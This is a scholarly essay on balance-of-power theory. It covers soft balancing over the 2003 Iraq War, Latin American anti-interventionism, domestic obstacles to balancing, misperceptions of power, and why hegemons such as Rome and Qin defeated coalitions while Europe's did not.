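Paul argues that France, Germany and Russia opposed the Iraq War to restrain American power as well as to avoid a bad war. He thinks they suspected that an easy victory would encourage Washington to attack other governments in the region. If so, they had a reason to obstruct the invasion even if they could not prevent it, because making this war harder might prevent the next one. Brooks and Wohlforth give a more ordinary explanation for each government's opposition.

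The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was trailing in the polls before the election of September 2002, with a poor economic record and many unhappy left-wing voters. After Vice President Dick Cheney gave a speech on 26 August calling for preventive war, Schröder turned his campaign against it and refused to take part in an invasion even if the Security Council approved one. Paul writes that Germans regarded the Council as the proper authority on the use of force, but Schröder's position made its decision irrelevant to Germany. It also gave Washington less reason to seek the Council's approval, so it makes little sense as an attempt to restrain the United States through institutions, though it does make sense as a way to win pacifist votes.

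Turkey's leaders wanted to cooperate. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who led the governing party, supported the American request because he thought it would give Turkey influence over post-war Iraq as well as the money. But many Turks remembered the Gulf War of 1991 as an economic disaster and feared that Kurdish independence in Iraq would encourage Turkey's own Kurds. The army and the opposition also expected the motion to pass, and they left the governing party to take the blame for an unpopular decision. The vote is weak evidence of any national strategy, because the result depended on three votes and a misunderstood rule.

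Russia had a possible $12 billion oil contract in Iraq and hoped to recover about $8 billion in Iraqi debt. Putin kept his options open and his closest aides tried to reach an agreement with Washington until early 2003, when Chirac convinced him that France and Germany would lead the opposition. Russia kept sharing intelligence with the Americans throughout the crisis. Putin sacrificed very little to restrain the United States.

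France is the hardest case for critics of soft balancing. When Chirac announced on television that France would vote against the second resolution, he connected his position on Iraq with his wish for a multipolar world. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that in the same sentence he described that world as one of large groups with harmonious relations. They think French officials mainly feared that a long occupation would increase terrorism, and that these officials considered France particularly exposed to it. Chirac also wanted to regain the leadership of the European Union by siding with Schröder. He had a domestic reason to welcome a popular cause as well, since he had won only about a fifth of the vote in the first round of the 2002 presidential election.

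French military preparations in late 2002 fit poorly with Pape's reading. France readied an aircraft carrier and discussed sending about 15,000 troops if Iraq defied the inspectors. A government that regarded American power as a threat would not have planned to help extend it. In early 2003 French diplomats also urged Washington not to seek a second resolution, and offered to voice disapproval but otherwise stand aside. The Americans refused because Tony Blair, the British prime minister, needed the resolution for domestic reasons. France had therefore tried to avoid the public confrontation that made soft balancing famous.

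The same evidence counts less against Paul's reading. A France that wanted to keep American power within institutions could accept a war authorised by the Security Council, because each authorisation would make it more normal for Washington to seek the Council's approval. Brooks and Wohlforth call this bargaining, since France used its veto to gain influence over American decisions, not to protect itself from the United States. They also point out that in 1999 France supported the bombing of Yugoslavia without the Council's approval. In that case France put a war it wanted ahead of the Council's authority. French officials clearly valued the Council as a check on Washington, but that seems to have been a secondary reason for their actions in 2003.

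### Balancing or ordinary friction?

In *Waiting for Balancing* (2005), Lieber and Alexander argued that soft balancing cannot be told apart from the disputes governments always have. They thought American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, so most other states had no reason to balance. Paul agrees that the major powers did not fear for their survival. The two sides disagree about whether limited opposition from states that feel fairly safe should be called balancing.

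American opposition to Britain's invasion of Egypt in 1956 shows why the acts themselves are poor evidence of soft balancing. The United States used the United Nations and financial pressure to obstruct an ally's war, as soft balancers are supposed to do. But Britain was the weaker state, so nobody concludes that the United States was trying to restore a balance of power. To identify soft balancing, we need to know why a government acted and whether it was trying to change its position in later disputes.

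Robert Art proposed that a government bargains when it uses the assets it already has to get a better result, and balances when it tries to gain more assets for the next dispute. By this test, the Turkish negotiations over money and Kurdistan were bargaining, while a French effort to give the Security Council lasting authority over American wars would be balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth would still call that effort long-term bargaining, because they reserve "balancing" for protection against a direct threat from the stronger state. Pape also includes indirect threats, such as terrorism provoked by an American war. The two sides could therefore agree about what Chirac did and wanted but disagree about whether he was balancing.

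The choice of definition matters because calling opposition "balancing" implies a prediction about what a state will do later. If France feared American power, it should have kept looking for ways to limit that power after Baghdad fell, but if it only disliked the Iraq War, its opposition should have faded with the dispute.

### What happened after 2003

On 29 April 2003 the leaders of France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg met in Brussels and proposed a European military headquarters separate from NATO. The proposal looked like a step towards hard balancing, and three of the four governments had blocked NATO help to Turkey two months earlier. The United States objected strongly, Britain and other EU members resisted, and in December the Europeans settled for a small planning cell. France and Germany did not substantially increase their defence spending to pursue the idea on their own.

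They also sought better relations with the Bush administration, and Brooks and Wohlforth report that this was well under way before Bush made conciliatory gestures after his re-election in November 2004. In September 2004 France and the United States sponsored a Security Council resolution, aimed at Syria, that called for foreign forces to leave Lebanon. In November France, Germany and Russia joined other creditors in cancelling 80 per cent of the debt that Iraq owed them. The three countries could have united around a shared grievance, because Washington had excluded French, German and Russian companies from its main reconstruction contracts in Iraq the year before.

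The cooperation of 2003 also did not make Russia a trusted partner for France and Germany. Russia became much more hostile to the United States, especially over NATO's enlargement and missile defence. But when Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, France and Germany joined the United States in sanctioning Russia. France also cancelled the sale of two warships to Russia, although one was ready for delivery. The later military cooperation between China and Russia did not grow out of the 2003 group.

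Pape can answer that he expected hard balancing only if the United States continued its aggressive policies, and the Bush administration did not invade another country after Iraq. The absence of a military coalition therefore does not refute his forecast. There is stronger evidence against his mechanism, because France, Germany and Russia cooperated closely for several months without coming to rely on one another for their security. Paul did not expect a military coalition while the major powers felt secure, so the outcome is consistent with his view, but it is also consistent with the critics' view.

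### Latin America between 1898 and 1936

An older case gives a better idea of what diplomatic resistance can achieve. In *Soft balancing in the Americas*, Friedman and Long (2015) studied Latin American opposition to the frequent American interventions that followed the Spanish-American War of 1898. They treat the Western Hemisphere as a separate unipolar system within a world of several great powers. In 1900 American income per person was nearly seven times the Latin American average. In 1906 the United States had 26 large modern battleships, while Argentina had five small ones and Mexico had none. Spain was too weak to help, and Britain was steadily withdrawing from the region, so Latin American governments had no realistic outside ally.

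Latin American states, led by Argentina and Mexico, tried to make intervention illegal. In Montevideo in 1933, the countries of the Americas adopted a convention declaring that no state had a right to intervene in another's affairs. The United States signed with a reservation, then accepted a stronger ban in Buenos Aires in 1936. By then it had withdrawn its marines from Nicaragua, in 1933, and Haiti, in 1934. Friedman and Long argue that the campaign contributed to a change in American policy that lasted into the 1950s. They add that the United States benefited, because it obtained more cooperation with less effort.

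These cases answer one of Brooks and Wohlforth's objections. For recent disputes, scholars have mostly had public statements, which leaders may make for show, but the archives for this period also contain private diplomatic papers. Friedman and Long used archives from several countries and found that governments really did aim to resist American intervention. They also reject the assumption that each alternative explanation counts against balancing. A government may restrain a stronger state partly because its interventions threaten local businesses or anger voters.

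It is harder to say how much difference the campaign made. The Depression had made occupations harder to afford, Nicaraguan guerrillas had fought the marines for more than five years, and many Americans were tired of such wars. The Latin American governments offered Washington a respectable way out of a policy that was becoming expensive and that it did not consider essential. When Washington feared communism in Guatemala in 1954, it organised a coup there despite the legal ban.

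The campaign also lasted nearly four decades, while the joint opposition to the Iraq War lasted a few months. The Latin American governments were trying to change the rules for every future intervention, so their effort passes Art's test more easily than anything Germany or Turkey did in 2003. Because the campaign did not lead to a military alliance against the United States, Friedman and Long infer that soft balancing need not be a step towards hard balancing. This inference supports Paul's version of soft balancing over Pape's.

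### A wider concept and its reviewers

In a 2018 book, Paul extended soft balancing to earlier centuries and to resistance against states other than the United States. His definition includes economic sanctions and informal coalitions that make a state's aggressive actions look less legitimate and its goals harder to achieve. Western sanctions on Russia after 2014 could therefore count, even though the United States, the world's strongest state, helped impose them. This broader definition makes the concept more useful for studying sanctions and institutions but less so for explaining how states respond to unipolarity.

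*Soft Balancing, Institutions, and Peaceful Change*, which uses this definition, argues that denying legitimacy can send a signal even when it changes little. It also points out that small states depend on legitimacy more than great powers do, because their survival rests partly on others recognizing their borders. A small state therefore has good reason to condemn any invasion, including one by a middling power, so its condemnation is weak evidence of its attitude to the unipole.

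Reviewers of Paul's book worried that the wider concept covered too much. Steve Chan wanted him to look also for cases in which his theory predicts soft balancing but none occurred. Without them, a collection of successful and failed attempts cannot show what causes governments to try. When Paul and several co-authors restated the idea in 2025, they compared it with soft law and soft power, which are also difficult to measure but can supplement hard law and hard power. The comparison with soft law seems too generous, because a lawyer can usually tell from an agreement's text whether it is binding, but a vote against an American resolution does not reveal the motive behind it.

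Bhubhindar Singh objected that Paul paid too little attention to domestic politics. Germany in 2003 illustrates the omission. Schröder's party had finished only about 6,000 votes ahead of its conservative rivals in the 2002 election. In February 2003 Angela Merkel, who led the largest opposition party, published an article in *The Washington Post* saying that he did not speak for all Germans. She and Schröder disagreed even though they faced the same American power and the same American plans for Iraq.

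## Domestic politics and misjudged power as obstacles to balancing

Disagreements like the one between Merkel and Schröder are hard to explain with theories that treat a state as a single actor. Before a country can balance, its leaders have to agree that a danger exists, choose a response and find the money and soldiers for it. They also have to estimate other countries' strength, which they often get wrong. Rose's *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998) grouped Schweller, Wohlforth and Thomas Christensen among the "neoclassical realists", who think relative power shapes foreign policy through leaders' perceptions and domestic politics.

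### Schweller's four variables

Schweller's 2006 book on underbalancing applies the term to a weak response only if the state faces "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" and its own efforts are essential to deterring or defeating that aggressor. A government whose help would make no difference is therefore not underbalancing, however little it does.

Two of his variables mainly affect whether a government is willing to balance. Elite consensus is how much leaders agree that there is a threat, and on what kind it is and what to do about it. Elite cohesion is how well they can work together. Politicians who agree about a foreign danger may still bring down one another's governments.

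The other two variables affect whether the government can obtain the resources. Social cohesion is the solidarity that makes people willing to pay taxes and serve in the army for the country as a whole. Vulnerability is the risk that the government, or the entire political system, will fall. A vulnerable government may hesitate to raise taxes and may fear the army it would have to enlarge.

### France, 1933 to 1936

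France between the world wars is one of Schweller's main cases. *Premonitions and Predictions*, a study of French expectations, describes a pervasive fear of falling behind Germany, which was more populous and industrial and was rearming. French leaders saw the danger but disagreed about what to do. Much of the left wanted to work with the Soviet Union, while many conservatives preferred Italy and feared communism at home. France signed a mutual assistance treaty with Moscow in May 1935, but the Chamber of Deputies did not approve it until February 1936, by 353 votes to 164, and the two armies never agreed on how they would fight together.

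French governments were also short-lived. Nine held office between January 1933, when Hitler was appointed chancellor, and March 1936. In February 1934 about fifteen people died when right-wing leagues and other demonstrators fought the police outside parliament, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the German border region that the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. France had a caretaker government and an election seven weeks away. Its generals said they could not act without mobilising. Mobilisation would have called up many voters and put more pressure on an already weak currency. The generals also estimated that Germany had 295,000 men in the region, because they counted paramilitaries. Germany had fewer than 40,000 soldiers and police there. Britain did not want to fight either. France appealed to the League of Nations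 and did not try to expel the German troops.

Domestic obstacles delayed French rearmament more than they prevented it. In September 1936 a new government approved 14 billion francs for the army over four years, more than the generals had requested. Arms production rose slowly at first, but *Premonitions and Predictions* finds an economic and diplomatic recovery at the end of the decade, when few people expected France to lose a war. The placement of France's best divisions contributed a great deal to its quick defeat in 1940, so the defeat is a poor measure of how much France had underbalanced.

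The four variables do not fully explain France's inaction in March 1936, since even a united French government might have hesitated to act without Britain. R. McKay Stangler, reviewing the book, thought that Schweller never quite answered the obvious objection that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Schweller calls Churchill's view of Hitler more accurate in retrospect than Chamberlain's, but denies that Chamberlain was simply naive or irrational. He points out that there were risks in both directions, because a government that treats a state with limited aims as a would-be conqueror may turn it into one.

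### Did anyone underbalance against the United States?

Germany and Japan mostly did not see American power as a threat after 1991. Because a state can underbalance only against a power it sees as a threat, their military budgets alone do not show that they underbalanced against the United States.

Schweller's variables help confirm this, because neither Germany nor Japan fits the pattern of a government that wanted to balance but could not. Germany had the same chancellor, Helmut Kohl, from 1982 to 1998, and could raise money for what it considered urgent. It introduced an income tax surcharge in 1991 to help pay for the Gulf War and reunification, and brought it back in 1995. Japan's governments were unstable, with seven prime ministers between November 1991 and April 2001, but in 1994 one of them, the Socialist Tomiichi Murayama, abandoned his party's long opposition to the American alliance.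 The main parties' views on American protection moved closer together even as they competed for office.

Japan might still have underbalanced against China or North Korea. Anyone arguing that it did must also account for its dependence on American protection, since a country can respond to a threat by relying on an ally without spending much itself.

Russia in the 1990s fits the theory better. Liberals and communists alike objected to NATO's enlargement, so there was fairly wide agreement that American policy was harming Russia. But Boris Yeltsin had used tanks against his own parliament in October 1993, and the army lost a war between 1994 and 1996 in Chechnya, a region of Russia with about a million people. The state collected taxes badly, paid its soldiers late and defaulted on its debts in August 1998. It could not have afforded a serious effort to balance even if its leaders had agreed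 on one.

The following decade provides a partial test. Vladimir Putin's government was much more secure, rising oil prices increased state revenue, and military spending roughly doubled after inflation between 2000 and 2010. But as a share of the economy, it rose only from about 3.3 to 3.6 per cent. If political weakness had been holding back a strong desire to balance, we would expect a larger increase once the government recovered. Even the weak Russia of the 1990s does not clearly meet Schweller's definition, which requires an aggressor that cannot be appeased. Washington enlarged NATO over Russian objections, but it also lent Russia money and admitted it to the Group of Seven rich democracies, which became the G8.

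### Russian power before 1914

Every government in these cases acted on estimates of strength. Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) uses diplomatic and military reports to reconstruct how strong Europe's leaders thought Russia was before the First World War. Their estimates often differed from the figures political scientists later used to explain the leaders' decisions.

Japan defeated Russia in 1905, in a war during which a revolution broke out in Russia. Wohlforth's evidence suggests that people at the time saw the balance of power as most lopsided that year, because Russia seemed nearly useless as a military power and only began to recover around 1910. A later study, based on standard data about population, industry and armed forces, reached almost the opposite conclusion, that the major powers were still roughly in equilibrium in 1905 and that the balance had shifted towards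 Russia, France and Britain by 1910.

The difference is large enough to affect statistical research on the causes of war. A well-known index of the concentration of power among major states runs from 0, if all are equal, to 1, if one state has everything. In the usual data, Russia has 18 per cent of the total before the war and the index is 0.208, one of the lowest values in the series. Wohlforth's adjustment, which lowers Russia's share to 10 per cent and adds the other 8 percentage points to Germany's, raises the index to 0.244, close to the average. It is therefore doubtful that war came when power was unusually evenly spread, as a researcher using the standard figures would conclude.

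German generals had once dismissed Russia, but by 1914 they dreaded it. In a conversation that spring, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then, while it was still more or less a match for its enemies. Wohlforth used an account of this conversation, which the history blog Roads to the Great War (2021) reprints. Russia's war minister later said that, even with French help, Russia would have been clearly inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary together until 1917 or 1918.

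Moltke's fear had some basis, since Russia was building railways towards the German border and planned to enlarge its army by 1917. But Russia had a revolution that year and accepted humiliating German peace terms the following March. The war did much to cause this collapse, so Moltke may still have been right about what Russia would have become in peacetime.

### Why estimates lag and then jump

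Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, offer a psychological explanation for such swings. In experiments, people who hear a number before making an estimate, including professionals, tend to stay too close to it. Leaders may similarly start from an old belief about a rival and adjust it too little. They revise it sharply only after a shock, usually a war, and are then slow to change the new belief.

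The researchers used these ideas to adjust the standard capability data for 1871 to 1914, then compared the results with German diplomatic documents. The adjusted scores matched German views of Russia and Britain better than the raw data did. German reports emphasised Russia's strength before its defeat in 1905. Afterwards they were dismissive, and the foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, asserted that "Russia knows that she stands no chance in war against us". However, historians had already described this swing and the model was designed with it in mind, so matching it was not a very demanding test.

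Would-be aggressors also rely on outdated estimates. Schweller argues that in the 1860s internal divisions kept Brazil and Argentina from responding properly to Paraguay, a smaller but far more united country. Its leader, Francisco Solano López, still thought of Argentina as the divided state it had been between 1852 and 1861. He went to war with both countries, and Paraguay lost disastrously.

The Gulf War of 1991 probably had a similar effect on estimates of the United States. Chinese forecasters had expected American decline since the mid-1980s. In early 1991 American-led forces destroyed much of a large Iraqi army in six weeks. In January 1993 China adopted a new military strategy that called for preparing to fight wars with advanced technology. A government has a reason to delay balancing if it expects the strongest state to decline, and it may also delay if it has just discovered how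 far behind it is and needs time to catch up.

### When to leave the task to an ally

The same error can make a government do more or less, depending on whose strength it misjudges. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Christensen and Snyder argue that the European powers tied themselves closely to their allies before 1914 because leaders thought attackers had the advantage, so an ally might fall before help arrived. In the 1930s, leaders thought defenders had the advantage, and each government left balancing to others because it could hope they would hold out without its help.

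Christensen (1997), in *Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940*, added another factor, leaders' estimates of how strong the countries nearest the threat were. A government has less reason to help an ally that it thinks can handle the threat alone.

Overestimating or underestimating an ally's strength can keep a state from helping it. In a hypothetical case, a rival has 100 units of strength, and holding it off takes 80. The state's ally on the rival's border has 65, and the state could add 30. If the state knows all this, it should help, because 95 units are enough. If it thinks the ally has 85, it will stay out and the ally will lose. If it thinks the ally has only 45, it may also stay out, because 75 units would not be enough, and it may seek terms with the rival.

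Mistakes about the rival's strength matter just as much. Suppose a defender always needs four-fifths of the rival's strength. If the third country thinks the rival has 130 units, it will conclude that 104 are needed and give up. If it thinks the rival has 75, it will conclude that 60 are enough and leave the ally to defend itself. Its beliefs about how hard defence is compared with attack also affect whether it helps. If it thought a defender needed 110 units against a rival with 100, it would help even an ally with 85.

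In 1866 Napoleon III stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria because he expected a long struggle that would leave France free to mediate. Prussia won the decisive battle less than three weeks after the fighting began, and four years later it defeated France. In the spring of 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the French that if Germany attacked Russia, people in Britain would tend to think Russia's resources could exhaust Germany in the long run without British help. In March 1933 Churchill, who wanted Britain to rearm, told the House of Commons that many people were saying "Thank God for the French Army". Confidence in that army also made it easier for others to keep the British army small, and Britain did not commit to sending a large army to France until early 1939.

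These mechanisms apply less directly to the years after 1991. A government can pass the buck only if there is someone to pass it to, and no other state was trying to hold back the United States. Overestimates of American strength could still have discouraged states from forming a coalition, by making the effort seem more hopeless than it was.

### Beckley's measure of power

Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual statistics overstate the power of large, poor countries. A billion people produce a lot, but they also have to be fed, housed and policed, and armies spend part of their resources keeping order at home. Beckley therefore wanted to measure net resources, or what a country has left after such costs. Since nobody has good figures for all of these costs over two centuries, he approximated net resources by multiplying GDP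 by GDP per person.

The most common alternative is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a country's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and soldiers. Four of the six largely measure size or heavy industry, and they do not subtract what the country must spend on its own people.

Two invented countries show how the measures can disagree.

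| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 200 million | 1 billion |
| GDP per person | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| GDP | $4 trillion | $6 trillion |
| CINC score | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Beckley's measure (Northland = 100) | 100 | 45 |

Southland's economy is 50% larger than Northland's and its CINC score is twice as high, but Northland is more than twice as strong by Beckley's measure. If we instead subtract an assumed cost of $3,000 per person from each country's GDP, Northland has $3.4 trillion left and Southland has $3 trillion. We would have to assume a cost of about $4,600 per person to get Beckley's ratio this way. His formula therefore implies a fairly high cost per person in this case, and Northland's true advantage could be much smaller.

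Beckley tested his measure in three ways. He studied long rivalries in which one country had more gross resources and the other more net resources: Britain and Japan against China, Germany against Russia, and the United States against the Soviet Union. The country with more net resources prevailed in each. Across wars and lesser disputes involving great powers over the previous two centuries, his measure predicted the winners more accurately than GDP or CINC did. Finally, he reran recent studies from leading journals with his measure in place of theirs, and in most of them the statistical models fitted the data better.

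The results are good evidence that CINC overrates poor, populous countries, but weaker evidence for multiplying the two figures, because other ways of allowing for costs might work just as well. Who wins a war also depends on allies, distance and how much each side cares, as the United States found in Vietnam.

Beckley concluded that the American lead was much larger than people assumed and that most trends favoured the United States. The output figures given earlier support the first claim more than the second. At market exchange rates, China's score on his measure was about 1 per cent of America's in 2006 and about 10 per cent in 2024. At purchasing power parity, it was about 41 per cent in 2024. The two 2024 results differ so much because the formula squares any difference in how output is priced. The absolute difference still grew in America's favour at market rates, but China closed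 much of the relative gap.

If Beckley is right, governments that judged power by GDP would have overrated China as a possible coalition leader, and Waltz's forecasts had the same weakness. But Beckley's formula does not show what those governments believed. Chinese research institutes had calculated their own scores for "comprehensive national power" since the 1980s. To explain Chinese policy, we need the numbers that reached Chinese leaders, even if Beckley's are better.

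### Three failures that look alike

A government that does too little to balance may have missed a change in power, been divided over how to respond, or agreed on a plan it could not pay for. All three produce small military budgets and weak alliances, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Failure | Evidence inside the government | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the change | Private estimates that underrate the rival or overrate an ally | A war or another shock |
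| Disagreeing about it | Sound estimates, but competing plans and close votes | An election, or an event that discredits one side |
| Lacking the means | Approved plans without money, recruits or factories | Growth, better tax collection or a more secure government |

Napoleon III underrated Prussia in 1866. French politicians in 1935 saw the danger but disagreed about an alliance with Moscow, and a year later the French government agreed on rearmament but had trouble getting factories to produce enough. A country's response can therefore look equally weak from abroad even as the reason for the weakness changes.

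Germany's leaders after 1991 saw how strong the United States was and mostly agreed that this did not endanger them, so Germany does not belong in the table. Europe as a whole is a less clear case. In January 2003, eight days after Chirac and Schröder jointly opposed a war in Iraq, the leaders of eight other European countries published a letter supporting the United States. A single European state would have had to settle that disagreement before it could respond to American power, but the fifteen governments then in the European Union could each follow their own view.

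## How often dominant states met coalitions in earlier history

European governments split in 2003 over how to treat a much stronger state, as others had before them. Many scholars assumed that such splits were exceptions, because the coalitions they knew best, against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, had all eventually won. But Levy and Thompson (2002), in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, pointed out that hardly anyone had systematically tested whether states balance against a state that threatens to dominate them. Several research groups tried to find out over the next decade.

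### Outside modern Europe

In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight case studies, spanning more than 2,000 years, of systems of states that few international relations scholars knew well. They reasoned that balance-of-power theory was developed to explain modern Europe, so European evidence could refute it but could not show that it holds elsewhere. Waltz had made a much broader claim, that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) published the findings in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*.

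Kaufman and his co-editors count a system as balanced if it has two or more poles. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, so a state can have hegemony over only part of a system. They classify a whole system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. By this rule, the Mediterranean under the Roman Empire was a hierarchy even though Rome never controlled Parthia or most of the German tribes.

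Two of the eight studies deal with Rome, which leaves seven settings.

| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | Persia ruled the Middle East but failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Greece and the Mediterranean | Rome defeated every other great power |
| India, c. 600–232 BCE | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into an empire covering most of the subcontinent |
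| China, to 221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built regional empires, which Spain then overthrew |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China stood above its neighbours, and Korea and Vietnam acknowledged its superiority |

In every setting except Greece, one state came to dominate, and even the Greeks were holding out at the edge of a huge empire. Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". These cases are enough to refute the claim that balance is normal everywhere. They are weaker evidence of how common hegemony is, since we remember Assyria, Rome and Qin largely because they won. So the editors also counted decades of balance and hegemony in a database covering most of known international history.

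Balancing can look more successful when measured by how long it lasted than by how it ended. In China's Warring States period, Qin eventually conquered its rivals, but only after several states had competed on fairly even terms for more than two centuries. That was about 85 per cent of the time before unification, if we date the period from 475 BCE and Qin's dominance from its victory over Zhao in 260.

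The editors' definition of balancing is also strict. An alliance counts only if it aims to check the state that might dominate the whole system. By this definition, a state that joins the potential hegemon to protect itself from a dangerous neighbour is bandwagoning, although Walt would say it is balancing against a threat. Several states did this during Rome's rise.

### How Rome won

The other peoples of Italy did try to stop Rome. In the Third Samnite War, from 298 to 290 BCE, Rome faced the Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls together. According to the Roman historian Livy, the Romans sent a force to ravage Etruria before the decisive battle in 295, and the Etruscans went home to defend their land. Rome then beat the Samnites and Gauls, who fought without Etruscan help.

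The Greek cities of southern Italy next brought in Pyrrhus, a king from north-western Greece. He won two battles with heavy losses, then left for Sicily in 278 BC to help other Greeks against Carthage, the main naval power of the western Mediterranean. Carthage had just made an agreement with Rome against him, but by 264 BC the two were at war.

After these defeats, opposing Rome in Italy made little sense. *Collections* (2023), a post on a history blog, argues that once balancing becomes impossible, every state does better to align with the leader. Rome made this fairly attractive, since most of the Italian communities it defeated paid no regular tribute but had to supply soldiers, who then shared in the plunder from the next war. The Greek historian Polybius put the number of Romans and allies fit to fight in 225 BCE at more than 700,000, and well over half were allies.

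The Carthaginian general Hannibal tested this arrangement. He destroyed a very large Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, after which much of southern Italy changed sides. Philip V of Macedon allied with him the next year. But Philip never sent an army to Italy, most of central Italy stayed loyal to Rome, and Rome kept raising new legions. Rome also found allies in Greece who were more worried about Philip than about Rome.

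In 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamum, two smaller Greek powers, asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome had just defeated Carthage and was arguably the strongest state in the Mediterranean, but the choice was sensible at the time because Rome was far away and Philip was close. Rome beat Philip in 197 and the Seleucid king Antiochus III a few years later, and rewarded both allies with territory. Then, after Rhodes tried to mediate in Rome's next war with Macedon, the Romans opened a duty-free port on Delos. Rhodian envoys complained that their city's harbour revenue had fallen from a million drachmas to 150,000.

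By 168 BC Rome could control the foreign policy of kings it had not conquered. Antiochus IV had invaded Egypt, and that year a Roman envoy met him and demanded that he withdraw. The envoy drew a circle around him in the sand and told him to answer before he stepped out of it, and Antiochus withdrew from Egypt.

### How Qin won

Qin, on the western edge of the Chinese states, was not an obvious winner in 400 BCE. From 356 BCE its minister Shang Yang registered households, rewarded soldiers with rank and land according to how many enemies they killed, and replaced hereditary nobles with appointed officials in more of the country. These reforms let the government tax and conscript far more of its people.

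According to balance-of-power theory, rivals should copy such reforms, and several did introduce some. Kaufman and colleagues stress that reforms which strengthen a state usually harm powerful people inside it. In Chu, the largest southern state, nobles murdered the reformer Wu Qi in 381, as soon as the king who protected him died, and much of his work lapsed. Qin's nobles also had Shang Yang killed, in 338, but the new king kept his reforms.

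Qin's rivals also formed coalitions. Five states attacked Qin together in 318 BC and failed. Three states led by Qi broke through Qin's main eastern pass in 296 BC and made it give back some land. As late as 247 BC, another coalition drove Qin's army back. So the other states saw the danger, and they sometimes won when they fought together.

Qin's opponents could not keep their coalitions together. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the volume's chapter on China, emphasises that a rising power can divide its opponents by offering some of them rewards. Sima Qian, the main ancient historian of the period, relates that in 313 BC Qin promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is a few hundred metres) if it abandoned its alliance with Qi. After Chu did so, Qin's envoy said he had offered only six. Chu was angry and attacked Qin without allies, but lost.

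Qi also frightened its neighbours. In 286 BC it conquered the rich state of Song, and two years later five states, including Qin, combined to crush Qi. They succeeded, but they had balanced against the wrong state, because Qi never again became strong enough to lead a coalition against Qin. Similarly, in 1519 the people of Tlaxcala in Mexico joined the Spaniards against the Aztecs.

Conquest made Qin stronger. In 316 BC it took the Sichuan basin, which irrigation later turned into a major source of grain. Han, the weakest of Qin's rivals, sent an engineer to persuade Qin to build a huge canal, hoping the work would exhaust it. Qin discovered the plot but finished the canal anyway, and gained a great deal of farmland.

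Whether conquest strengthens a state depends on how much of the conquered strength it can use. Suppose a leading state has 30 units of strength and seven rivals have 10 each, or 70 together. The leading state attacks them one at a time and loses 3 units in each war. If it can use 80 per cent of each conquered rival's strength, it gains a net 5 units per war, and after three wars it has 45 against the remaining rivals' 40. If it can use only 20 per cent, it loses a net 1 unit per war and has 27 after three. It must be able to use more than 30 per cent to grow stronger. Registers, roads and appointed officials raise the share a conqueror can use, while rebellions lower it.

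Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the furthest away, stayed out of the fighting until the other five had fallen, and by then its armies could do nothing to stop Qin. Sima Qian reports that Qi's chief minister was taking Qin's money. Qin's empire lasted fifteen years before rebels overthrew it, but the next dynasty kept much of its administration and held most of China together for four centuries.

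### Why Europe was different

Europe also had ambitious conquerors between 1495 and 1945, but none kept control of the continent. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. The threshold was a one-third share of military strength, which Fiammenghi later used in his curve. Below that share, a leading land power was one rival among several, and other states had more pressing disputes.

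This result is consistent with the history of Rome and Qin, where coalitions also formed but then lost. A coalition's formation is some evidence of what governments feared, but its success also depends on which states stay in it and what the conqueror gains from each victory.

Europe's coalitions benefited because strong states kept joining from outside. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that powers on the margins, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance when a state at the centre was about to win. However, Qin and Rome also began on the margins of older and richer systems, and they conquered those systems rather than restoring the balance.

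Even in Europe, balancing was less regular than the famous wars suggest. In *Balancing, Stability, and War* (1996), Rosecrance and Lo argued that Napoleon threatened the system at least as much as the Soviet Union later did, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union and not against him. Their claim overlooks the coalitions that did fight Napoleon, but it fits the changes of side that Wohlforth described. More broadly, the historian Paul Schroeder found in a 1994 article, which Kaufman and colleagues also draw on, that European states often hid from a threat, joined the stronger side, or sought a general agreement to settle the problem, and that many balanced only after these had failed.

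### Armies and navies

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, then compared Europe with the global maritime system over the same five centuries. They found that balancing coalitions often formed against leading land powers in Europe but much less often against leading sea powers. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. So they did not find the absence of a coalition against the United States puzzling.

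Their explanation, which the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces at length, starts from the difference between armies and navies. A large army can invade, take land and replace a government, which a navy mostly cannot do. Leading sea powers have also usually kept small armies. They build fleets to protect trade and want access to markets, which they can often get without ruling anyone. Other great powers may resent the terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more. They also have reasons to side with the sea power, such as help against a dangerous neighbour, commercial gain, or a share of the spoils from a war it is likely to win.

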